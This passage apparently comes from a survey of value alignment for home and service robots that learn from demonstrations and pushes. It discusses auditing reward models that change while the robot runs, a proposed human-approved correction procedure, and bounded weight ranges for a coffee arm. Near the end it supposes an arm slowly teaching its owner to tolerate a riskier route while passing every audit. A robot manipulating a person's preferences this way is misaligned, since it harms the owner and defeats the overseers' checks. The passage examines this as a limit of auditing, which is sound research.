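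In *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026), people who care for older adults taught a pair of robot arms over three visits and chose their own tasks on the last visit. *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) notes that most studies of robots in public places look at isolated encounters or pool different users, so they can't show how any one person changes. None of the robot studies in the table updated a person's value weights from one week to the next, so it is an open question whether a robot that did would gradually change that person.

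### Auditing values that keep changing

If a robot's value model changes while it runs, the version an inspector approved may not be the one the robot later uses. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose learning the reward model from expert data alone, before and separately from any robot that will use it. Engineers could then inspect the model, edit it and reuse it in other machines. After an accident, they could also check whether the reward model was wrong or the robot had optimised it badly.

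The reward model can still change, but only through a fixed procedure. Automated attackers search for situations that it scores wrongly, and human experts decide which flaws matter and how to correct them. Each correction must withstand new attacks, pass tests on behaviour already known to be good, and get a person's approval before it takes effect. So far this is a proposed design, which the paper illustrates with a toy example.

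Malomgré and Simoens mainly object to methods that mix the reward with the robot's policy. Their objection applies strongly to robots that learn from takeovers by adjusting a large network. It applies much less to the coffee arm, which keeps its three value weights separate from its planner, so anyone can read the weights and see which push changed them.

The case for adapting anyway is that expert data can't include what a particular owner wants on a particular morning. In the uniform-prior experiment, players didn't trust the advisers that kept their own weights, even though those advisers were easy to audit. McKinlay and colleagues' review likewise concludes by defining value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents. A review process that ends with human approval also takes far longer than the second or so a robot arm has to respond to a push.

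For small models, a robot could do both. An auditor could approve a range for each of the coffee arm's three weights and let the owner's pushes move the weights freely within those ranges. The score is a weighted sum, so if a safe path outscores a dangerous one at all eight combinations of extreme weights, it also does so at every setting in between. The auditor can therefore check that comparison without knowing what the owner will want. This shortcut doesn't exist for a network with billions of parameters. The check also wouldn't reveal an arm that was slowly teaching its owner to put up with the high route, because every setting along the way would have passed.
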